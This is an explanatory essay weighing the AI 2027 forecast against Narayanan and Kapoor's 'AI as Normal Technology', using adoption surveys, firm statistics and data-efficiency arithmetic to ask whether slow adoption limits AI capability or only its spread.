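# Does slow adoption limit how capable AI becomes, or only how widely it is used?

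## What do the two sides claim?

Much of the public argument about the pace of artificial intelligence (AI) is between the views in two long pieces published in April 2025. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which an AI company uses its own models to speed up its research and reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, largely inside the laboratory. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect profound but slow change, with large economic and social effects "on the timescale of decades". Part of the dispute is whether slow adoption limits how capable AI becomes, or only how widely people use it.

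Arvind Narayanan is a professor of computer science at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor works with him there. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*. Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology* lists its authors as Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. Kokotajlo was already known as a forecaster, having written an essay in 2021 about what 2026 would look like. His opponents Narayanan and Kapoor call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" in a guide to their own essay, published in September 2025 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They add that his predictions about its social effects mostly got the direction wrong, which he has conceded.

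The exchange lasted most of the year. That April, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan and Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, looked for evidence that could decide between their views. Cotra thinks very rapid progress is plausible within years, which puts her on the forecasters' side with the *AI 2027* authors. In the summer, the AI Futures Project replied directly to the essay with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor credit to Alexander. In November, people from both camps published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

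### From a language model to a reorganised firm

Narayanan and Kapoor identify four stages in how a new idea changes society, which they adapt from older theory about how innovations spread. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a summary that the two authors checked in draft, lists the stages as invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion, though Narayanan's own labels for the last two vary from talk to talk. They see a "speed limit" at each stage, their term for anything outside the technology that caps how fast the stage can go. Narayanan's World Bank slides, which share the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*, use software to illustrate all four stages.

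Invention here refers to the large language model itself, a program that learns from an enormous amount of text and can then write prose and computer code. A better model has more capability, meaning that it can do more when someone tries it on a task, whether or not people actually use it for that task. Narayanan says the limit at this stage is herding, in which researchers crowd around popular ideas, as they did when the field sidelined neural networks for decades. In a passage quoted by the AI Futures Project, he and Kapoor cite a study of more than a billion citations across 241 subjects, in which Johan Chu and James Evans found that new ideas have a harder time breaking through in fields that publish more. But they qualify this limit with "perhaps" and say that their argument about impact would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast.

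At the innovation stage, a company turns the model into a product, such as a code editor that writes and corrects a program while the programmer works. The difficulty is now reliability, meaning how consistently the system does a task correctly, including in rare and awkward cases. A model that produces a working program nine times in ten is very capable but may still be a poor foundation for a product. Narayanan told the publisher O'Reilly that people expect software to behave the same way each time, and that companies have had some very bad launches when their AI products didn't. Cotra doubts that capability and reliability are so clearly separate. She thinks that noticing and correcting one's own mistakes is itself a capability, in which models were still below human level in early 2025, and that a model that gained it might become reliable without years of patching.

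Once the editor works well enough, its maker can deploy it, which means making it available to users. For software, this can take an afternoon. Adoption is separate and happens when a person, team or firm decides to use it. In Narayanan's example, the early adopters are individuals who make simple apps with the editor. They have to learn what it is good for, where it goes wrong and how to work around the failures, so learning curves and safety limit adoption at this stage.

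Diffusion is the social process by which use spreads and deepens, including changes to work, organisations, laws and norms. For example, a business software firm writes one program, and thousands of clients adapt their working habits to it. Narayanan argues that if a prompt were enough to produce complex software, this arrangement would stop making sense, and the firm's developers would sit down with each client or team and generate a program for it on the spot. The firm would be very different, and its clients would have to change too. He expects this shift to take decades and thinks its pace has little to do with how fast models improve. He compares it to the electrification of factories. Early attempts brought factory owners little advantage, and the large gains came when they saw that electricity could power many small, specialised machines around the building.

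Each stage also needs its own measure. Narayanan pairs invention with benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems), products with "uplift" studies (which compare people who have a tool with people who don't), early adoption with surveys, and the last stage with economic statistics. Much confusion comes from mistaking one measure for another. Narayanan and Kapoor write in AI as Normal Technology that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a new model at once, but that number doesn't show how many of them use it, for how long, or for what.

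### The ladder of generality

Stage four could take fifty years while models in the laboratory improved every month, so nothing so far implies that capability must grow slowly. But Narayanan and Kapoor also make a claim about capability. As Second Thoughts summarises it, they argue that later stages depend on earlier ones, and that the earlier ones can advance only through feedback from the later ones. Inventors need products, and product makers need users, to find out what to fix.

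They explain this by describing progress in AI methods as a "ladder of generality". Each rung is a more general method than the one below, and it reduces the work of building a new application. Programmers once wrote out rules for each task. Machine learning let them collect examples instead, and large language models make building a translation app almost trivial. If the trend continued to a top rung, artificial general intelligence (AGI), one system would do everything without anyone having to develop applications.

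Narayanan and Kapoor think the trend fails for a large class of important real-world tasks that developers cannot easily simulate and in which errors have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, needed only hours of play against itself to surpass every human at chess, since losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice, but they had to practice on roads, where safety limited how much each round of testing could grow, and the process took over two decades. Narayanan summarizes the general claim on a slide: "Learning from the internet is over. Now AI needs to learn by doing."

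A company can't simply buy or generate the missing experience, partly because much of what an organisation knows is tacit knowledge that nobody has written down. Firms guard much of what they have written down as trade secrets, or must keep it private by law. Other knowledge doesn't exist yet. To find out whether a drug or an economic policy works, somebody has to try it on people, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that societies probably won't, and shouldn't, let AI developers scale up such experiments quickly.

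In the conversation with Narayanan, Cotra restated the limit as two kinds of delay. Developers must wait for real-world data, and people may not want to be test subjects while the system still has bugs. Narayanan agreed on this but made one correction. He said a system can learn to handle odd cases without programmers writing special code for each, but it will often have to learn inside real organisations doing real tasks.

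Narayanan and Kapoor make two claims, one stronger than the other. The weaker claim is that AI's effects on society will arrive slowly however fast the models improve. The stronger is that the models themselves can't improve fast without real-world use, at least for consequential work. They hold both, but don't always give them the same weight. In the September guide, they base their slow timelines on the weaker claim. They say they are not predicting that capabilities will hit a wall, and that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough tomorrow should move anyone towards or away from their view.

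### The reply from the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project disputes six of the essay's theses. Two of them bear on adoption and capability.

As evidence that AI spreads slowly, Narayanan and Kapoor cite about fifty uses of software that predicts individuals' behavior, such as criminal risk, insurance risk and child maltreatment. Most still rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old. The two also cite a hospital tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, that looked accurate in its maker's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. The AI Futures Project answers that hospitals and courts are the most conservative adopters, and that the most aggressive ones will set the pace. A hospital that buys a sepsis predictor needs meetings, a contract, technicians and staff training, whereas a doctor who wants a chatbot to check a treatment plan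 can type the plan in, often without the institution having any say.

The group then says the adopters that matter most in its scenario are AI laboratories, governments (especially politicians and their staff) and armed forces. The argument depends mostly on the laboratories, which face little regulation, know the technology better than anyone and already use their own models at work. If those models speed up AI research, and the research yields better models, capability could climb steeply while the average hospital is still deciding whether to adopt AI. This step assumes that the feedback from automated research would be strong enough to outweigh whatever else slows research down.

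The AI Futures Project responds to the thesis about speed limits by arguing that nothing about driving itself required the two decades that self-driving cars needed. A teenager can learn to drive within months while practising only now and then, and some become tolerable drivers in twenty hours or less. The group blames AI's poor data efficiency. Data efficiency describes how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill, and the group sees no reason why AI should stay as inefficient as it is now or stop improving once it matches people. It treats data efficiency as an input to forecasts and expects it to improve along with everything else. It applies the same reasoning to social knowledge, arguing that ChatGPT already holds a few hundred million conversations a day and that a sufficiently efficient learner could learn a great deal from them. This example partly supports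 Narayanan and Kapoor's point, since those conversations exist only because people use the product. But the group denies that developers must wait for another slow round of adoption before they have enough to learn from.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to about whether change will come in a jump. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the automation of AI research to increase gradually, with no single moment of take-off. The AI Futures Project agrees that its own curves are continuous, but notes that a continuous curve can still be steep, like the face of Everest.

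Narayanan and Kapoor chose not to answer the reply point by point because they felt it mostly didn't address their arguments. They did respond on recursive self-improvement, in which AI is used to improve AI. They think the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie largely outside the system, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design. In a footnote, they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement arrives.

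### What they agree on, and where they part

The November statement grew out of a two-day workshop held in July 2025 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank. The participants, including Kapoor and Larsen, tried to find strong disagreements about the near term but couldn't. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who also attended, then brought the two camps together and wrote the first draft of a text about what they agreed on.

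Much of the debate depends on "strong AGI", which both sides define as AI that can learn, adapt, generalise, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and so can do virtually everything people do, only faster and cheaper. Both sides agree that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. When it automates one task, people move to another. When it automates part of AI research, some other part becomes the bottleneck, so research speeds up, though not dramatically. They also agree that things "would not be normal at all" if somebody developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade. The *AI 2027* side adds that normality might end somewhat earlier, as AI gets close to that level. Deployment is part of the agreed condition, and Narayanan and Kapoor did not agree that an undeployed system would by itself upend the world.

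They also agreed that AI systems might outscore the best humans on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but none of them would be much surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. Both sides accept that benchmark scores overstate how useful AI is, but they disagree about how much. The forecasters treat some benchmarks of research engineering as important evidence of how near AI is to automating AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think the tests measure real work poorly, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next fifty years.

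Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, did not regard 2027 as their best guess either. Asterisk reports that in November 2025 their median dates for strong AGI were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland, each two to four years later than his median when the scenario came out.

The two sides disagree most deeply about where strong AGI could come from. Narayanan and Kapoor regard it as "a joint property of the system and its environment", meaning that what a system can do depends partly on the tools, records, permissions and working practices around it. On this view, a company cannot finish building strong AGI in a laboratory by making its language models larger. It would need a feedback loop with the real world, and the speed of that loop would determine how fast it progressed. They accept that their framework will have failed or stopped being useful if strong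 AGI is developed and deployed within the decade. *AI 2027* presents today's models as the forerunners of strong AGI and forecasts that progress will accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research, which on its account can happen inside the companies.

Narayanan told Cotra that the most convincing experiment against his view would be to develop some real-world skill purely or mostly in a laboratory. He suggested driving a car, planning a wedding, or drafting an effective legal complaint after talking to the client.

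## How fast is AI being adopted?

Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence for slow adoption begins with decisions that can seriously harm people. Their earlier paper, *Against Predictive Optimization*, lists about fifty uses of prediction in such decisions. In a passage of their essay that the AI Futures Project quotes, they write that most of the software relies on regression, which combines a few hand-picked facts about a person into a score. Developers rarely chose random forests, a more complex method, and they found no transformers, the design behind today's language models.

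They think safety is a major reason for slow adoption. The more complex a model is, the harder it is for its developers to foresee every situation it will meet in use. Epic's sepsis tool, for example, missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. Regulators often require caution, as the US Food and Drug Administration does when it supervises medical devices.

These examples all concern an older kind of AI, and the AI Futures Project calls them a relic of the 2010s debate. They still support the narrower point that old methods can last for decades after newer ones appear when an institution has to approve a system and the system's errors hurt people.

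### From users to hours

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) reports a national survey from August 2024 of about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64. About 39% used generative AI, meaning programs such as ChatGPT that produce text or images on request. The essay rounds this to 40%. On the days when people used generative AI for work, three quarters of them spent an hour or less on it, according to *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), NBER's summary of the study. From answers about how often and how long people used it, the economists estimated that AI was assisting between 0.5% and 3.5% of all work hours in the country.

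The economists then assumed that people produce 25% more per hour when they use AI. If people use it for 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours, labour productivity across the economy would rise by 0.125% to 0.875%. The 25% figure is the median result of five randomised trials, not a survey finding. The economists warned that results from small trials might not hold across the economy.

The essay's range was already out of date when it came out in April 2025. The economists had surveyed workers again in November 2024, with different questions about time. The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity*, published in February 2025, put the share of hours assisted by AI at 1.3% to 5.4%. The economists also stopped relying on the trials and instead asked users how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without AI.

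The survey has run every quarter since. The economists have revised their August 2024 figures upwards (from 39% of adults to 45%), so the table uses only the newer series.

| Americans aged 18 to 64 | Second half of 2024 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI | 45% | 62% |
| Workers who use it for their jobs | 33% | 45% |
| Workers who used it for their jobs in the past week | 28% | 39% |
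| Work hours assisted by AI | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Work hours saved, by workers' own estimates | 1.4% | 2.2% |

AI now assists about one work hour in sixteen. This is nearly twice the top of the essay's range, partly because the questions changed. Workers estimate that each assisted hour saves them about twenty minutes. If they are right, the 25% assumption was probably not too high, but people may overestimate how much time a tool saves them.

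Most of the growth in hours spent using AI at work seems to come from new users. The St. Louis Fed interprets the figures in the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* to mean that existing users are also using AI more. But *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that the average time per week among people who use it for work has stayed flat since late 2024. The quarterly figures in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming) fit that finding better. Between the end of 2024 and spring 2026, the share of workers using AI for their jobs grew by almost half, and the hours grew by only slightly more.

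The AI Futures Project says AI "appears to be the fastest-spreading technology ever". The 2024 survey partly supports this. About 39% of American adults used generative AI two years after ChatGPT's release, whereas only 20% used a personal computer three years after the IBM PC went on sale. The lead came from use at home. At work, the two technologies spread at about the same speed, with 28% of workers using AI after two years and 25% using PCs after three. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a PC was expensive while a chatbot costs little or nothing, and that the comparison leaves out how many hours people spent on either. Both objections seem right to me, because the comparison shows only how easily people can start using a technology.

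### Doctors and lawyers who did not wait

The AI Futures Project expects professionals to adopt AI quickly wherever they can do so on their own. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and one of its members, a doctor in the San Francisco Bay Area, thinks that figure is about right. The public mostly hears about lawyers using AI when one cites a case that a chatbot made up, but the project also cites a 2024 study in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in one year.

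In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor look at what professionals use AI for. They discuss an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors used AI, but that majority included doctors who used it to transcribe dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. They don't think asking for a second opinion is reckless, since even an unreliable system can help a doctor catch a mistake. They expect malpractice liability and professional codes to keep most doctors from leaving the decision to AI.

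The 76% and 12% figures almost certainly cover different behaviours or different groups of doctors. Neither measures how often doctors consult a chatbot or how much weight they give its answers, and both are about two years old, so they are weak evidence about medicine in late 2026.

The forecasters have better evidence that workers go around their institutions. In early 2024, about 5% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI, but in August of that year 28% of workers told Bick and colleagues that they used generative AI for their jobs. Bick and colleagues concluded that people were using it in firms that hadn't officially adopted it. Small businesses show the same pattern. In a 2026 survey for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation, reported in MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI*, 19% of workers said that employees exploring on their own had mostly driven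 adoption, and 11% credited guidance from the organisation.

Employers still matter. In the 2024 survey, 83% of workers whose employers encouraged them to use AI did so, compared with 7% of those who reported no encouragement. Employers may encourage AI mainly where it is already useful, so the gap doesn't prove that encouragement causes use. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) also found a close link between encouragement and adoption across Europe and the United States.

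More recent data on individual tasks help explain who adopts AI first. Bick and colleagues showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupations and asked which ones AI regularly helped with. Some exposure scores, which researchers use to predict where AI will be useful, explain about half of the variation in adoption. However, according to Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a short version of the working paper, only 16.8% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants use AI, against a predicted 61%. Doctors and others who prescribe treatments also use it for that task less than the scores predict, and the economists point to privacy rules and the consequences of errors. Workers who research laws and legal precedents use it more than predicted. The economists think that workers who can decide how to do their jobs often find uses that the scores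 missed.

The boldest users determine how quickly AI is adopted for some professional work, as the forecasters say. A lawyer can start using it to look for precedents right away, but a secretary handling patients' records usually can't, however good the model is.

### Having a model and using it

Even people who already use ChatGPT can leave its new capabilities mostly unused. In the autumn of 2024, OpenAI began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer and are good at things that older models couldn't do. Narayanan told O'Reilly that, by the admission of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, fewer than 1% of free users and under 7% of paying users were using them on a given day almost a year later.

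This is what the two authors mean by saying that deployment is not diffusion. They make a similar complaint about a popular chart showing ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months. Curious people will try a free product that everyone is talking about, but two months is too short for anyone to rearrange their work. A year later, the total had apparently grown only to about 200 million.

But a lag in use can end abruptly, as it did with thinking models. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it added a switch that automatically chose between a quick answer and a slower one, and the use of thinking models rose dramatically. Narayanan and Kapoor count this as a success for product development, the second of their four stages. It also shows that slow human habits don't explain every gap between capability and use. Users didn't need years to learn when to pick a thinking model, because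 the product began choosing for them.

AI is not yet routine across ordinary jobs. Bick and colleagues call current adoption "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but fewer than 3% of tasks have an adoption rate above half, and none reaches 70%. Even among people doing nearly identical work, only a minority use it. The economists think experience explains part of the difference, alongside barriers such as privacy rules and the consequences of errors. Workers who have used AI for at least six months apply it to more of their tasks, which suggests that adoption will deepen as workers gain experience.

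### Counting firms

Government statistics on firms' AI use are hard to compare over time because the survey question has changed. The Census Bureau, which surveys American businesses every two weeks, used to ask whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". On that wording, the share rose from 4.6% in early 2024 to 10% in September 2025, according to Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group. A firm that used AI only to answer customers' emails could reasonably have said no. In November 2025, the Bureau began asking about use in "any of its business functions" instead (Federal Reserve, 2026). The share jumped with the broader wording, so the jump is not evidence of growth in adoption.

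Just before the Census question changed, adoption seemed to be stalling. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* cited responses to the old question, which showed use falling at the largest firms, and two surveys of workers. Jon Hartley and colleagues found that the share of workers using generative AI at work fell from 46% in June 2025 to 37% in September. Bick and colleagues found that daily use at work had barely risen in a year, from 12.1% to 12.6% of working-age adults.

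Most of the later figures don't show the stall. On the new wording, the share of firms using AI was between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). It had reached 24.6% by early October, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, in which the consultancy Kent Applied charts the Bureau's data. Kent Applied starts a separate line where the Bureau reworded its question, so some of the rise might still be due to wording. The exception is the survey by Hartley's group, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, updated in November 2026, lists as showing a fall in use at work while two others show a rise.

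Kent Applied's figures show that AI use among health care and social assistance businesses rose from 18.1% to 27.6% in under a year, which puts the sector slightly ahead of American business as a whole. This makes it hard to call the whole sector slow to adopt AI. It doesn't refute what Narayanan and Kapoor say about high-stakes decisions, because the figures count a clinic that uses AI for billing the same as one that uses it for diagnosis.

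Estimates of AI adoption depend heavily on which firms are counted and how. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the turn of the year, and that those firms employed 32% of workers. Adoption is much higher among large companies. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) calculated from the October data that 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees use AI. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms were using AI.

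### What has changed inside firms

Access and first use have spread fast on almost any of these measures. The amount of work people do with AI has grown more slowly, and there is little sign yet that firms have reorganised around it or gained much from it. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that in August 2026, 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it every day. About half said their organisation had brought in AI tools, and a quarter said it had given them a clear plan for using the tools. Among employees of organisations that had adopted AI, 65% thought it had helped their productivity, while 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work got done.

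Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives and found that more than two thirds used AI regularly themselves, for an average of an hour and a half a week. Nine in ten of the executives reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

That is hard to reconcile with workers saying that AI saves them time, unless much of that time never turns into measured output. In the Chamber of Commerce Foundation's survey, 59% of small-business workers who gained time from AI used it to do more or better work, but 28% used it to avoid overtime and 23% took breaks or dealt with personal matters. Only 6% of those who used AI had it run workflows with minimal human involvement. Most had fitted it into the job they already had, much as early factory owners fitted electricity into buildings designed for steam. The executives expect larger gains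 over the next three years, but their average forecast is a productivity increase of only 1.4%.

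## Does slow adoption imply slow growth in capability?

Someone could accept every survey figure on adoption and still expect AI models to improve very fast, because surveys count users and hours, not what the newest model can do in a laboratory. The AI Futures Project complains that Narayanan and Kapoor look only at the most conservative adopters. Behind this is a charge that they have run two things together, the spread of AI and its progress. Whether they have depends on which of their arguments one has in mind, since "slow adoption limits AI" can mean at least three things:

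- The effects claim: slow diffusion delays what AI does to the economy and society, however capable the models are.
- The field claim: where errors are costly and simulations are poor, models can't become very capable until people use them in that field.
- The general claim: models can't become very capable across the board without real-world use, because developers need either the data or the money that comes from it.

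Adoption surveys provide direct evidence only about the effects claim. Inferring either of the other two claims from them requires a further assumption about how models learn or how companies pay for training.

### Which of these do Narayanan and Kapoor make?

They make all three claims in different places, but defend the effects claim most often. Their September 2025 guide in AI as Normal Technology predicts slow timelines because "impacts will be slow and gradual even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". The original essay likewise calls the speed of progress in AI methods "not directly relevant to the question of impacts", in a passage that the AI Futures Project quotes. In his conversation with Cotra, Narayanan predicted gradual change for the rest of the world "no matter what happens inside AI companies".

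In the guide, the two authors accept that many readers find this thesis "almost tautological", and they call it a very weak claim. Benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, so somebody can slow or redirect them at many points between the laboratory and society. The claim is hard to refute, but it holds at any speed of capability growth, so it can't be used to predict that speed. Anyone who cites it as a reason to expect slow progress in the laboratory makes the mistake that the forecasters complain about.

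Narayanan and Kapoor's plans for measurement fit this reading. AI as Normal Technology describes their plan to turn the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps), into an early warning system for when agents cross capability thresholds that could transform work in some domain. They think crossing a threshold is necessary for such an impact but not always sufficient, and they expect each crossing to test their theses about non-technical barriers more severely. Such a system would be of little use unless capability could advance well ahead of adoption.

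Narayanan and Kapoor make the field claim in their essay when they discuss the ladder of generality. In the passage quoted by the AI Futures Project, they exclude "real-world applications that cannot easily be simulated and in which errors are costly" from the trend towards easier development. Narayanan states the claim more broadly on one of his World Bank slides: "Adoption puts a speed limit on innovation". But in his four stages, innovation means turning a model into a product, so the slide commits him only to the view that product makers need users.

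Narayanan told Cotra that the difficulty of collecting data and the severity of errors are related but distinct problems. He found OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that searches for information and writes a report, more useful than a web agent for shopping. Deep Research produces text for somebody to read, whereas the shopping agent takes actions, and its mistakes can be costly. The field claim is most convincing where both problems occur, as in driving.

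The general claim is much broader, and it underlies Narayanan and Kapoor's position, in the joint statement that Asterisk published, that strong AGI "won't be developed in the lab". Narayanan also relied on it in an exchange with Cotra. She worried that companies might use AI mainly to speed up AI and hardware research, earning just enough to keep going and not bothering with a great personal assistant because it would be much easier to build afterwards. Narayanan thought this unlikely because "much of the learning has to happen through deployment".

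Second Thoughts interprets the essay as making the general claim too, writing that "every turn of the crank in AI progress will have to wait" until the previous version is widely deployed. But wide deployment may not be necessary, since a developer whose model has to learn inside real organisations might manage with a few dozen willing clients. So even if models must learn from use, slow adoption slows their progress only if they need more use than early adopters will supply. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on this further premise, which the adoption surveys can't establish.

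Some of the confusion comes from the word "capability". When Narayanan and Kapoor describe AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment, they make adoption part of the definition. They also argue, in a passage quoted by the AI Futures Project, that power, "the ability to modify one's environment", is what matters, rather than intelligence. On that view, a hospital makes a model less capable by refusing to connect it to patients' records. The forecasters could accept this usage without changing their forecasts. The only substantive disagreement is about what a model can do once it has the task, the tools and the records.

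For competitive tasks, even that can be hard to determine. In his conversation with Cotra, Narayanan asked how an AI could be good at running a company if every rival could use a copy of it. Cotra agreed that such abilities are relative. She mentioned a proposal by the writer Steve Newman to track what share of the open problems on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code, is solved by AI rather than people. Once AI can solve one kind of problem, programmers will use it for all problems of that kind, leaving only the problems it can't solve. On a measure like this, fast adoption would make AI look less capable.

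### The most cautious adopter and the least cautious

It seemed to Cotra that she and Narayanan were answering different questions. She compared the difference to that between a universal quantifier, which covers every member of a group, and an existential quantifier, which requires at least one. AI will take a long time to replace every last job, because the date depends on the most conservative adopters in medicine, law and other heavily regulated fields. Cotra was asking when the first explosive consequences might occur, which depends on the boldest adopter.

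Suppose a capability first exists at date *C*, and each possible user waits some time *d* before using it. The first dangerous use comes at *C* plus the shortest *d*, and full automation comes at *C* plus the longest. If the boldest user waits a month and the most cautious waits forty years, these dates are almost forty years apart, and whether AI spreads quickly or slowly depends on which one matters. The average delay in a survey doesn't give either date.

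Cotra was especially worried about illegitimate and harmful uses, because regulation and people's preferences don't hold these back as they do helpful ones. Fraudsters, for example, don't need the board approval that a hospital might. The AI Futures Project similarly argues that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace, though its main examples are laboratories, governments and armed forces.

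Narayanan accepted that massive risks would come before full automation. But he said the world faces these crises "even without AI" and that it's unclear how much AI adds to them. In April 2025, he thought the world was in a pretty good place on cybersecurity and a terrible one on pandemics. Cotra asked what he would do if a randomised trial found that AI could help high school students make smallpox. With low confidence, he said he would rather control other bottlenecks, such as access to the materials, than pause AI development. He could see a case for some version of a pause if the evidence was compelling and openly available models weren't competitive with the best ones. On his view, then, even the boldest user can run into obstacles outside the model, so the shortest *d* need not be close to zero.

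The quantifier argument makes the effects claim much less reassuring, because slow diffusion across the economy doesn't guarantee that the first large effect will be slow to arrive. But the argument doesn't determine *C*, the date at which the capability exists. If models have to learn from use, the capability could arrive late for both criminals and hospitals, so Cotra needs a separate reason to expect it early.

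Her distinction helps with one part of that problem. A developer that needs experience from a thousand organisations only has to wait for the thousandth to sign up, and in a large economy the thousandth will still be very quick. But bold adopters may all be in the same few fields, and a thousand software start-ups provide little experience of surgery. Slow adoption is therefore a weaker reason to believe the general claim, though the field claim is mostly unaffected.

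### How many examples does a job take?

The AI Futures Project responds more directly to the claim that models must be used before they can improve. The time a learner takes to gather experience is roughly the number of examples it needs divided by the number it gets each day. Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the daily supply, which is kept low by safety concerns and the harm experiments could do to society. The AI Futures Project focuses instead on how many examples are needed, and says that predictions of decade-long feedback loops assume future AI can't become more data-efficient than today's AI, or at least not more data-efficient than people. It sees no justification for that assumption.

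The project expects AI's data efficiency to improve as AI gains computing power, uses better algorithms and contributes more to its own development. Data efficiency may have a limit, but the project sees no reason to place it at the human level, particularly since people's data efficiency varies by orders of magnitude.

In her conversation with Narayanan, Cotra said that companies hope to improve data efficiency by training models to notice and correct their own errors, then giving them a great deal of practice in domains where practice is easy to get. After 10 million attempts at various video games, a model might need only 10,000 pieces of real data on long tasks, instead of 10 million, to become a lawyer or a machine-learning engineer. Cotra used these figures to illustrate the strategy, not as estimates, and she did not say how quickly the real data would arrive.

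Suppose a trial yields 100 examples a day. Collecting 10 million would take about 274 years, but 10,000 would take 100 days. The table also covers some cases in between and a trial a hundred times as large.

| Real examples needed | Time at 100 a day | Time at 10,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 274 years | 2.7 years |
| 1 million | 27 years | 100 days |
| 100,000 | 2.7 years | 10 days |
| 10,000 | 100 days | 1 day |

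A hundred times as much use saves as much time as a hundredfold gain in learning efficiency. Slow adoption could therefore limit capability if a developer's model learns so inefficiently that it needs many users rather than a small trial. If practice elsewhere cuts the amount of use needed only tenfold, the small trial still takes 27 years. The illustration therefore depends mostly on its assumption of a thousandfold cut, which it does not establish.

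It also assumes that one example is as useful as another. If a particular complication turns up in one legal case in 10,000, a model trained on 10,000 random cases has a more than one in three chance of never encountering it. For a system that has to be reliable in rare cases, such gaps could matter more than average performance. Developers could look for unusual cases or make them up, but making them up takes a good simulation, which these fields lack.

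Finally, the arithmetic leaves out the wait for each example's result. If a lawsuit takes two years to resolve, a developer could start 10,000 of them within 100 days and still wait two years to learn which arguments worked. If the model then has to try something new, the wait begins again. Better data efficiency may reduce the number of rounds, but each round will still take as long as a lawsuit does.

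Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest on drugs and economic policy, where they see "hard limits to the speed of knowledge acquisition". The AI Futures Project replies that people have advanced social science mostly by reading history and dealing with others, and only rarely by running formal experiments. A very efficient learner might therefore learn more from existing records than anyone has so far. That's plausible for some questions about institutions, but less so for a new drug, because existing records can't include reactions that nobody has had yet.

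The forecasters are right that no law of nature fixes data efficiency at today's level, and Narayanan doesn't say otherwise. In his exchange with Cotra, he said that closing the gap between capability and reliability would most likely take a long time, but that this is "not logically required". The forecasters and Narayanan disagree about how fast data efficiency will improve, and having no reason to think it will stay fixed is not evidence that it will improve a thousandfold in a few years.

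Learning from few examples is also hard to measure. Cotra had looked for a reproducible test without success, because it's difficult to confirm that a model doesn't already know what it is supposed to be learning. Narayanan suggested giving a model a phrasebook for a language missing from its training data. Cotra had seen a paper that tried this, but found it unsatisfying because the model never had to become fluent. They agreed that human-level fluency would be the result to look for.

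Even a complete success would not refute the effects claim. A model that had learned to practise law from 10,000 cases would still need clients, and probably some change in the rules about who may represent them. The success would, however, remove the need for data, which is the basis for the field claim and half of the general claim. The other half is about money. Technologik's post *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* expects AI to shorten the time needed for each gain in capability, but holds that deployment still matters for justifying the cost of training.

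### A limit that has nothing to do with adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor also give a reason AI methods might improve slowly even if everyone adopted AI tomorrow. The number of machine learning papers doubles in under two years, but they doubt that volume is a good measure of progress and suggest looking at how often new central ideas replace old ones. The transformer has dominated for most of the past decade despite well-known limitations. Its dominance would fit Chu and Evans's finding that new ideas are less likely to catch on in fields with many papers.

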